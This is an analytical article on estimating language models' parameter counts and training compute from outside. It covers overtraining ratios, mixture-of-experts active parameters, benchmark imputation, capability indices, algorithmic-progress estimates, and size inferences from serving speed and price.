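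The larger or better model in a family also doesn't always take more compute to train. Alibaba used about 30% less pretraining compute on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 than on the dense 32-billion-parameter one, because the larger model has only 22 billion active parameters. Llama 4 Scout took nearly twice as much compute as Maverick, though Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters.

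DeepSeek's two V4 models offer some evidence that size estimates depend on the type of test. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that Flash did worse than Pro on knowledge tests, which it attributes to Flash's smaller size, but achieved comparable results on reasoning tasks when given a larger reasoning budget. The small-scale experiments on factual questions and code showed a similar pattern. An outsider might well estimate a larger size for Flash from its reasoning scores than from its knowledge scores. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of overtraining, because Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters as Flash and almost six times as many in total.

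### What counts as a parameter or a token

For mixture-of-experts models, comparing an estimate with the wrong parameter count can reverse the direction of the error. The Chinchilla rule puts the Qwen3 flagship at 199 billion parameters, which is close to its total of 235 billion only by coincidence. The same calculation gives 157 billion for Kimi K2, about five times its active parameter count but less than a sixth of its total.

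Estimating compute from size is even riskier. Suppose an outsider correctly estimated that Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and applied the rule to that figure. They would assume 20 trillion training tokens, not far from the true 15.5 trillion, but overestimate the compute 40-fold, because they would count all trillion parameters for each token when only 32 billion are active. The usual warning that size-based estimates of compute are too low applies only to estimates based on active parameters.

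The amount of text in a token also varies between tokenizers. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and estimates that the same text would have come to more than 15 trillion with any of the tokenizers it used for comparison. Alibaba enlarged its vocabulary from 150,000 to 250,000 tokens for Qwen3.5, which The Decoder says should speed up processing for most languages by 10% to 60%. If a new tokenizer fits more text into each token, a developer can train on the same text with a lower ratio of tokens to parameters and less compute. These differences matter little when the ratio is wrong by a factor of ten, but they can account for much of the gap between two similar models.

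The published token count usually includes repeated text. The Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 32B on up to 6 trillion tokens by making one and a half passes over its data. That is 188 tokens per parameter, of which about 125 are distinct. The compute formula should use the total including repeats, since every pass takes the same amount of compute.

Synthetic text, which other models write or rephrase, also complicates the count. According to the tracker, 5.5 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens in the data for Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic. The company Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens from a dataset for which its data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Meta said it used no text from other language models to pretrain Llama 3.1. If a model learns more per token from synthetic text than from other text, it would look larger or more heavily trained than it is.

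Generating the text takes compute too, though often not much. NVIDIA used a Qwen3 model with 3 billion active parameters to write about 2.1 trillion tokens for Nemotron-3 Nano. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, this took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2.4% of Nano's pretraining compute. With a 100-billion-active-parameter model, it would have taken 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 80% of Nano's pretraining compute.

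Some models also change during training. The Technology Innovation Institute trained a 7-billion-parameter Falcon 3 on 14 trillion tokens, enlarged it to 10 billion parameters and trained it on another 2 trillion tokens. Multiplying the final size by all 16 trillion tokens overstates the compute by about 36%. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text. Kimi K2.5's ratio is 484 tokens per active parameter without this second stage and about 950 with it.

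Distillation can matter far more than any of these. Meta used a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, as a teacher for Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick's own pretraining took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth, made while Meta was still training it, was 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 23 times as much. None of Behemoth's compute appears in Maverick's row of the table. DeepSeek used distillation at a later stage. It trained separate V4 specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then a single model to imitate them.

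### Do closed labs train the same way?

Closed labs also sell families of large and small models and need to hold down serving costs. They may also train a whole family on the same dataset, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, a closed model whose parameter and token counts it published. *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion parameter Max* reports that the model has a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the same number as the open Qwen3 models.

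If Qwen3-Max uses the same share of its parameters for each token as the open Qwen3 flagship, it has about 94 billion active parameters, was trained on about 380 tokens per active parameter, and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Chinchilla rule would then overstate its active size by a factor of 4.4. This is good evidence that keeping a model closed didn't change how Alibaba used its data. It is weaker evidence about labs that release no large open models.

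The technical gap between open and closed models is probably too small to matter here. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 improved scaling efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. At that pace, four months of progress would improve scaling efficiency by a factor of about 1.4.

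Demand is a bigger difference, because a closed lab serves every token its customers use, while other companies and individuals can run an open model at their own expense. The accounts of Z.ai, which develops the open GLM models, suggest that this matters. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) counts $216 million of research compute spending by Z.ai in the year to mid-2025. It estimates that 12.3% of this, about $27 million, went to the final training runs of released models, compared with $9 million for serving.

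According to the refitted law, a developer with that balance of costs should use only about 45 tokens per parameter. Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens, or about 720 per active parameter. The company may have expected its traffic to grow, or wanted a model that others could run cheaply. The best ratio for a mixture of experts may also be higher than 20, even before counting serving costs.

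MiniMax comes closer to what the cost model predicts. Denain and Wu put its share at 22.6%, so it spent about $32 million on final training runs and $38 million on serving. That would justify about 180 tokens per parameter, while MiniMax-01 has about 260 per active parameter. The comparison is rough because the accounts cover slightly different periods and about 40% of the training spending went to a video model. Still, the two companies show that an open developer's ratio can be several times higher than its serving costs would justify, so a high ratio in an open model doesn't prove that a closed lab with similar costs would choose the same.

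The smallest open models are the least useful guide to closed ones. Many people run them on their own computers, where memory limits the model's size and there are no other customers' requests to process at the same time. A developer building for such machines has to choose the size first, and can then improve the model only with more or better training. That helps explain why one 0.6-billion-parameter model was trained on 60,000 tokens per parameter. A closed lab could serve a model ten times that size cheaply, so its ratio would probably be much lower.

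Hardware also affects the design of larger open models. The Next Web's *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) describes a new Qwen model designed for accelerators with limited memory, a constraint the article attributes to export controls. American labs with better access to chips have less reason to limit total parameters or to copy the ratio of active to total parameters in Chinese models.

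Closed labs may also have more training text. None of the open models in the table used more than 40 trillion tokens, while the unnamed source that Patel cited put one frontier model at 150 trillion. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have 400 tokens per active parameter if trained on 40 trillion tokens and 1,500 if trained on 150 trillion. An outsider who knew the active size but assumed 40 trillion tokens when the true number was 150 trillion would underestimate training compute by a factor of almost four. If they assumed the Chinchilla ratio instead, they would underestimate it by a factor of about 75.

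Distillation across companies makes open models a less reliable guide to the link between compute and capability. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. They also mention that GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they consider this very weak evidence of distillation because web text could have the same effect. Some closed models have had no such help, and Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company used no larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If distillation from a closed model raised an open model's scores, a closed model with the same scores may have needed more training compute than the open model did.

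The large open mixture-of-experts models are the best comparison for a closed flagship. Those released since the start of 2025 with at least 30 billion active parameters and a published token count were trained on about 260 to 950 tokens per active parameter, in the upper part of the range that the cost models gave for flagships. Some older models had lower ratios, such as Hunyuan-Large, from November 2024, at about 135 in Epoch AI's table. The newest open flagships have 95 to 104 billion active parameters, and training a model of that size on 30 to 40 trillion tokens would give a ratio of about 300 to 400. A lab with more text or heavier traffic could go well above that, and one with a much larger model would probably fall below it.

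## Compute estimates from benchmark scores

Researchers can also estimate a closed model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of open models whose training compute is known. If a closed model scores as well as an open model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, one might guess that it took about 10^25 FLOP too. Epoch AI developed this idea into a procedure called benchmark imputation and applied it to closed models such as Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The procedure doesn't use the Chinchilla rule, so it avoids that rule's errors, but it still depends on the ratio of training tokens to parameters in a way that is easier to overlook.

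### From scores to FLOP

Epoch AI begins by collecting scores on many benchmarks from models whose training compute it knows, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4. For each benchmark it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays low for weak models, climbs through the middle and flattens near the maximum score. In its simplest form, the curve gives the score s as

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log C))

where a and b are fitted constants. To estimate a closed model's compute, one solves this for C:

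log C = [ln(s / (1 − s)) − a] / b

Each benchmark gives its own estimate, and the final figure is the median of them.

A single benchmark would be a poor guide to training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI finds that scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Many of Epoch's scores have standard errors of about 3 points, and a 3-point error changes the implied compute by a factor of 1.8. Errors of the same size distort the estimate much more near the top of the curve. On a curve that runs from 0 to 100%, one point at a score of 95% corresponds to as large a change in compute as five points at 50%.

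Epoch AI checks the method by leaving out a model with known compute, fitting the curves to the others and estimating the omitted model's compute. The estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

The last step is to use whatever is known about the developer's hardware. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google didn't publish enough detail for a direct count, so Epoch AI combined benchmark imputation with a hardware estimate and arrived at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. A hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. Overtraining can't distort this estimate, because the chips' total arithmetic is the same however the developer divides it between parameters and tokens.

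Averaging the two kinds of estimate therefore dilutes any error from overtraining. If imputation gave a third of the true compute and the hardware estimate was right, their geometric mean would be too low by a factor of only 1.7. Epoch AI took a geometric mean of this kind for Llama 3 70B, combining the 6ND figure with one from reported GPU hours, which explains the higher of the two figures it gives for that model. The size of any such error in the Gemini estimate depends on how much weight each method had, but the published summary gives only the total.

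Epoch AI's database labels 3-fold intervals "confident", 10-fold intervals "likely" and 31-fold intervals "speculative". A 10-fold interval around the Gemini figure would run from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI also warns users to leave imputed values out of any study of how scores depend on compute. An imputed value comes from the fitted curve, so it agrees with the curve whatever the model's actual training compute was. Adding a hundred such models to a regression would make the relationship look tighter without adding any information about it.

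### The missing ratio

The curve relates score to compute but leaves out the ratio of training tokens to parameters. *ÜberWeb*'s table includes two small open models with very different ratios. SmolLM3-3B has 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, while LFM-2.5-1.2B has 1.17 billion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. Both took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a curve based on compute predicts the same score for both. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts a clearly higher loss for the smaller model. With compute-optimal training, reaching the smaller model's loss would take less than a quarter of the compute needed to reach the larger model's, although both models' ratios are well beyond the range in which anyone has tested the law carefully.

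Krajewski and colleagues' law for test scores has separate terms for parameters and tokens, so it could distinguish these two models. But an outsider can't solve it for a closed model, because one score can't determine two unknowns. The compute curve gives a single answer because using it amounts to assuming that the closed model's ratio of tokens to parameters resembles those of the models used to fit the curve.

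Let h be the factor by which overtraining raises a model's compute above the minimum for its loss, and g the compute-equivalent gain of its recipe. If h₀ and g₀ are the values for calibration models with the same score, then

estimated compute / true compute = (g / g₀) × (h₀ / h)

This resembles the earlier formula for estimates based on Hoffmann and colleagues' law, except that the comparison is with recent models. The compute estimate is too low if the closed model is more overtrained than those models and too high if it is less overtrained.

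To get a rough size for the error, one can take the six models in Epoch AI's cross-validation, whose ratios run from 39 to 1,875 tokens per parameter. Under the refitted law, their average h is about 1.85. The first column of errors in this table compares a closed model with that average, assuming equally good recipes:

| Closed model's tokens per parameter | Compute estimate, compared with the average | Compute estimate, compared with Llama 3.1 405B |
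|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7× too high | about right |
| 200 | 1.2× too high | 1.5× too low |
| 1,000 | 1.9× too low | 3.4× too low |
| 2,000 | 3.0× too low | 5.3× too low |

For a closed flagship, the second column of errors is probably the better guide. Developers train their largest models on fewer tokens per parameter, so the ratio isn't constant along the calibration curve. At the top of the curve, the open models with known compute in 2024 were Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B, both close to compute-optimal. If a closed mixture-of-experts model was trained on several hundred tokens per active parameter, an estimator who compares it with these two will underestimate its compute, unless its recipe was good enough to make up the difference. At 400 tokens per active parameter, a twofold gain from using experts would just about make up the difference.

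The falling ratio also makes the curve too steep. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, training compute grows 53-fold. Because the larger model is also much less overtrained, the refitted law predicts as much improvement as a 270-fold increase would bring at a constant ratio. If a closed lab kept its own ratio constant and increased compute tenfold, someone using the Llama 3 curve would infer only about a fivefold increase.

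### What the Llama 3 restriction cures

Epoch AI fits its curves only to models with known compute that score at least as well for that compute as a curve fitted to the Llama 3 family alone. Its published GPQA Diamond scores show why some restriction is necessary. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% eleven months later with a twentieth of the compute. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, released four months before V2, used nearly as much compute as V2 but scored 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

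Removing old models makes the remaining recipes more like those of the closed models under study, but it doesn't make the ratios alike. It may even push the calibration set towards lower ratios, because an overtrained model scores lower for its compute and is more likely to fail the test. The overtrained models that pass tend to have unusually good recipes that compensate for this.

The standard is also uneven. The 8-billion-parameter model at the lower end of the Llama 3 curve was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, and the 405-billion-parameter model at the upper end on 39. According to the refitted law, overtraining raises the smaller model's compute about fivefold and the larger model's by only 4%. A small model can therefore meet the standard with a much weaker training recipe than a large one.

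If overtraining were the main source of error after the restriction, the cross-validation should show it. Models with low ratios would get estimates that are too high, and models with high ratios would get estimates that are too low. Epoch AI's results, arranged by ratio, look like this:

| Model left out | Tokens per active parameter | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
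| Llama 3.1 405B, alone | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5× too low |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with its family | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2× too high |
| Qwen2 72B | 96 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1× too high |
| Llama 3 70B, with its family | 214 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2× too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 248 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9× too high |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 386 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6× too high |
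| Llama 3 8B, with its family | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1× too low |

Only Llama 3 8B, in the last row, clearly fits the expectation that overtraining makes estimates too low. It is by far the most overtrained model in the set, and its error is about as large as one would expect. From 39 to 386 tokens per parameter, the estimates are mostly too high. The largest overestimate is for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model with the second-highest ratio. Differences between training recipes seem to matter more than ratios here, though six models are too few to conclude much. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, which is the AI Act's threshold, but the method would have put both above it.

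Post-training alone can produce errors this large. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, but they scored 38% and 45%, respectively, on GPQA Diamond. On the usual slope, that seven-point gap would imply nearly four times as much compute for Llama 3.1. Some of the gap could be chance, since the scores have standard errors of 3.7 and 2.3 points.

The restriction therefore accounts for old training recipes but not for the ratio of tokens to parameters. For a flagship trained on a few hundred tokens per active parameter, the uncorrected ratio adds an error of perhaps a factor of two to a method that is already off by about that much. For a small, cheap model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, the estimate is likely to be several times too low, unless distillation from a larger model has raised its scores.

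The only independent check on an imputed value is weak. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Amodei said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic made a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI converted that cost to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The imputed value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls in that range, but so would a value half or twice as large.

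### Measuring capability without compute

Researchers can also compare models without using a common compute curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) started from the fact that model families turn compute into capability at different rates. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying abilities that would account for the differences. Three components explained about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% alone.

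Within a family f, each component S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to each model family, so a heavily overtrained family can have a different line from a compute-optimal one. The general component followed these lines closely, with R² above 0.9 in each family. Ruan and colleagues also fitted curves to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger ones would do on tasks such as arithmetic and unscrambling words. Predictions based on the components were much better than those based on training compute. They think this is because FLOP aren't comparable across families, which is also the basic objection to benchmark imputation.

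The method works for closed models because it needs only their scores. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions. They did this without any figure for GPT-4's compute. They can also express a model's ability in "Llama-2-equivalent FLOPs", the compute that the Llama 2 family would need to match it.

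This figure is in FLOP, but it doesn't estimate how much compute the developer used. To convert it into such an estimate, an outsider would need θ_f and ν_f for the closed family, which requires knowing the true compute of at least two of its models. The scale also reflects Llama 2's ratios of tokens to parameters, which fall from 286 in the smallest model to 29 in the largest. Under the refitted law, a tenfold increase in compute at a constant ratio would appear as only about a sixfold increase on this scale.

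Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, drop compute completely. Their model gives each AI model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, so that

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is a sigmoid. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. (C_m is a capability here, not a quantity of compute.) Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can place all of them on one scale, even two models that share no test. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

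Overtraining can't bias the index as a measure of capability, because the fit uses no information about training, but it can distort compute estimates derived from the index. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. Ho and colleagues measured how fast capability rises with compute in three generations of Llama. Raising GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's by compute alone would take about 190 times as much compute using the Llama 2 slope, and about 6,300 times as much using the Llama 3.1 slope.

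A single index score also hides how a model's results vary across tests. Small-scale experiments suggest that an overtrained model should look larger on coding tests than on factual ones, but averaging removes that difference. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models consistently did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which requires images. They attribute this to what each lab chose to optimise, which would be hard to separate from any effect of overtraining.

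### Measured progress in training efficiency

Researchers use the same kinds of data to measure algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Despite the name, this includes progress from better data. Ho and colleagues write capability as

C_m = k ln F_m + b

where F_m is training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimate k within model families, then track b over time. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement at all to fiftyfold.

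Where a model's compute is known, overtraining makes its training methods look worse, because the developer used more compute than it needed to reach that loss. Suppose the typical ratio rose from 400 to 1,240 tokens per parameter in one year, in line with the 3.1-fold growth that Epoch AI found for open models. Under the refitted law, this would raise the compute behind a given loss by a factor of 1.9, and a sixfold improvement in methods would appear as only about threefold. The effect was much smaller early on, since the same 3.1-fold rise from 20 tokens per parameter requires only about 12% more compute.

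The fall in ratio within a family works in the same direction. It inflates k, so the researcher credits compute with gains that came from better methods. If the true k were a fifth lower, the sixfold estimate would become ninefold even with the same growth in b. Llama 3.1 doesn't fit this account, however. Its ratio falls more than those of the earlier families, so its k should be the highest, but Ho and colleagues measured the lowest, 0.12 against 0.18 for Llama and 0.20 for Llama 2. They don't know why, though something other than the ratio must be lowering it.

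When outsiders underestimate a closed model's compute, they overestimate progress in training efficiency. For example, a closed model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP might match a year-old model trained with 10^25, a twofold improvement. Suppose the closed model has 46 billion active parameters and was trained on 400 tokens per parameter. An outsider who knew its size but assumed the Chinchilla ratio would estimate 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP and report a fortyfold improvement.

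*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a more general problem with estimates from existing models. Labs differ in the quality of their methods, and they choose how much data to use knowing how good those methods are. A widely cited earlier estimate, which puts algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, assumes that the quality of methods depends only on the date. If labs with better methods also train on more data, a regression attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the data and understates progress. It overstates progress if better methods let labs make do with less data.

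Labs with better methods may train on more data, because they attract more customers and so have more reason to overtrain for cheap serving. But there is some evidence that better methods go with less data. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a data exponent β of about 0.37, while the earlier estimate was 0.04. From this gap, Whitfill calculates that progress could be overstated by a factor of about nine, but calls the calculation very much a first pass. The factor applies to the exponential growth rate, so threefold growth a year would shrink to about 13% a year. In simulations with a true rate of 45%, a correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods lowered the measured rate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%.

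Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate is the highest of the prominent ones. Scher grouped models by their score on an index of benchmarks and recorded, at each level, every model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models gives the rate at which the compute needed falls, which Scher calls catch-up progress. A weighted average over the levels was about 60-fold a year and the median was 16-fold, with individual levels ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of only about three- to fourfold, though they don't all measure quite the same thing.

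Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that Scher's result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Shah thought their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily improve on them. When Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause, but noted that the average had still fallen considerably.

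Overtraining doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 405B took so much compute, since its ratio of training tokens to parameters was close to optimal. But the exchange shows how much the starting model can matter. At one capability level, the trend line begins with Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that level about a week later with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training methods did not improve thirteenfold in that week. Similarly, Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute, a rate that would compound to more than 200-million-fold over a year. In both pairs, the compute of at least one model is an outsider's estimate, so errors of the kind described here directly affect the slope.

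Scher's method has an advantage over a regression because it follows the models that used the least compute, so a heavily overtrained model usually drops out unless its recipe is good enough to offset the extra compute. For example, Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later and scored higher with about a tenth of the compute. Alibaba had trained the newer model on roughly 12,000 tokens per active parameter and the older one on about 250, so overtraining can only have made this gain look smaller. Reasoning training raised the newer model's score, but even the two base models' scores were close.

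Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives an overall estimate of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Because that interval is so wide, a twofold correction for overtraining matters less than it would for a precise estimate. The correction matters more when comparing two labs, because one may have trained for cheap serving and the other for the lowest training cost.

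### Reasoning models and current practice

Reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches models to work through a problem at length before answering, weakened the link between scores and compute more than overtraining had. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was probably built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The added training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. On the old GPQA curve, scores rose 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so an estimator using it would have concluded that o1 took about 260 times as much compute as GPT-4o.

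Part of the gain came from using more compute for each answer, which training estimates don't include. Reinforcement learning also contributed. It raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Epoch AI therefore doesn't impute compute for reasoning models. It lists o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as above 10^25 FLOP without giving figures, reasoning that their developers probably built them on large models and had enough hardware. It also declined to impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model was newer than the calibration models and better methods would have made its compute look too high. For Claude Opus 4, it used Anthropic's earlier models to make a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

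This rule excludes nearly all frontier models of 2026, because they are reasoning models. Epoch AI's notes still describe imputation as an option when other information is scarce, but their example is the leading models of 2024. For newer models, Epoch AI publishes a capability score and leaves training compute to be estimated from other evidence. The capability score uses a model's best result across all settings, including reasoning length, so it would be an even worse basis for estimating training compute than the older scores were. Anyone who still wants to run such a regression can avoid the circular data by using DataHub's March 2026 copy of the database, which has separate fields for estimation method and post-training compute.

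The newer evidence comes from hardware. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* announced estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving. These totals don't depend on any ratio of tokens to parameters, and they set an upper limit on the compute a lab could have put into one model. That limit can be far above what the model's training took, because the totals don't show how the lab divided its capacity among models.

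## Size estimates from serving data and from memorised facts

Outsiders can't separate a model's size from its training tokens by measuring its capability, and chip totals give them only an upper limit on its compute. An independent estimate of the parameter count, combined with the pretraining loss, would identify one point on the equal-loss curve, so nobody would have to assume a ratio of tokens to parameters. Outsiders have tried to estimate the parameter count from how fast and cheaply a company serves its model, and from how much the model has memorised. Training length has no effect on a model's speed. But a model is more likely to remember a fact it has seen more often, so estimates based on memorisation may again fail to separate size from training tokens.

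### Speed and price

To generate a token, the chips must read every active parameter from memory and do about 2 FLOP per parameter. Both steps limit how large a model can be at a given speed and price.

A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can read about 38 terabytes a second from memory. If a customer receives 100 tokens a second and the server produces them one at a time, it can read at most 380 gigabytes per token, enough for 380 billion parameters at 8 bits each. The practical limit is lower because the server also has to read stored data for each conversation. But a company can raise the limit by spreading the model over more chips, or by using a small model to predict several tokens ahead and the large one to check them in one pass.

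Price gives a looser limit. If an H200 costs $3 an hour and runs at full efficiency, $10 buys enough computation to generate a million tokens with a model of about 6 trillion active parameters. The limit falls to 600 billion at 10% efficiency, and to 120 billion if the company also charges five times its costs.

Speed and price together are more useful for estimating a model's size than either is alone. A company can cut its costs by processing many requests at once, because the hardware then reads the parameters once for the whole batch, but each customer gets tokens more slowly. A service that is both fast and cheap therefore probably runs a small model.

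For a mixture of experts, the total parameter count also matters when batches are large. If each token uses a tenth of the experts, chosen at random, 64 tokens will together use 99.9% of them, so the chips have to read almost the whole model at every step. The amount of arithmetic still depends only on the active parameters.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, applied this reasoning to two leading models of the time. OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with an internal Epoch AI model of how fast and cheaply H200s could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. GPT-4o came out at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters in total. (OpenAI never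 published GPT-4's size, and Erdil used the widely reported figure of 1.8 trillion.)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15. A very efficient company might barely have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above its costs and guessed that Sonnet had 400 billion parameters.

Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. An error that large greatly changes the compute estimate for an overtrained model. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, if a model were a quarter of the optimal size and an outsider took it to be half, they would put its training compute at 1.26 times the minimum instead of 4.5 times.

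The estimate is also of total parameters, while training compute depends on active ones. A commenter on the blog post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that roughly one in eight of GPT-4's parameters are active. If GPT-4o has the same share, about 25 billion of its estimated 200 billion parameters are active, whereas all 200 billion would be active in a dense model.

Part of Erdil's case for a larger Sonnet was that its speed hardly fell with 100,000 tokens of context. This is weaker evidence than it looked, because companies can design attention in many ways, so two models of equal size can slow down at different rates. In 2026 Epoch AI measured how long GPT-5.6 and Claude models take to produce their first token as the prompt gets longer, and the two families behaved very differently. The delay for the GPT models curved upwards, as one would expect if attention took up much of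 the computation.

### Why the models shrank

Erdil gives four reasons why models became smaller after GPT-4. First, demand surged, so labs overtrained smaller models and probably distilled them from larger ones. Second, labs moved from Kaplan and colleagues' rule to the Chinchilla rule. Third, models began to generate long chains of reasoning, which made fast, cheap tokens more valuable. Fourth, labs started using compute to generate training text, which lets them put more compute into a model without making it larger.

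A small model of a given size could therefore have taken very different amounts of compute to produce. Even with an exact parameter count, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had overtrained GPT-4o, distilled it or trained it on synthetic text that took a lot of compute to generate.

Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. The closed labs haven't published the sizes needed to check this forecast. Among open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, more than GPT-4's reported total.

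### Serving estimates in 2026

Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, estimated model size from price alone. For each year, they fitted a power law between parameter count and input price to models of known size from a public database, then applied it to closed models. Although the correlation between size and price rose from 0.38 for 2024 models to 0.80 for 2026 models, the method gave Claude Opus 4.6 about 46 trillion parameters, GPT-5.4 about 11 trillion, and GPT-5.2 Pro about 145,000 trillion.

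Premoli and colleagues consider the last figure likely inaccurate, because GPT-5.2 Pro costs far more than the models they used for calibration. Pricing can distort the estimates for other models too. Inferred size grows with the square of the price in their 2026 estimates and with the cube in their 2025 estimates, so a company that doubled its price just to earn a larger margin would make its model look four or eight times as large. Margins on closed models are also likely to be higher than on the open models used for calibration, because any hosting company can offer an open model and undercut the others.

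Overtraining can also distort size estimates based on price. A closed lab can charge more for a better model, whatever the model costs to serve. If extra training makes a small model as good as a larger one, the lab can sell it at the larger model's price, and a size estimate based on price will be too high for the same reason as one based on capability.

Other estimates are based on server memory. In the comments on *My picture of the present in AI*, one writer put GPT-5 at 300 to 900 billion total parameters. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, and to serve a model efficiently, a company should use only about half of that for parameters, leaving the rest for customers' conversations. That is enough for about 320 billion parameters at 8 bits each. Another commenter preferred 2 trillion, partly because Nvidia's chief executive had shown slides of a "GPT-MoE" of that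 size. A server with eight of the newer B200 chips has 1.5 terabytes of memory, enough for 2 trillion parameters at 4 bits each.

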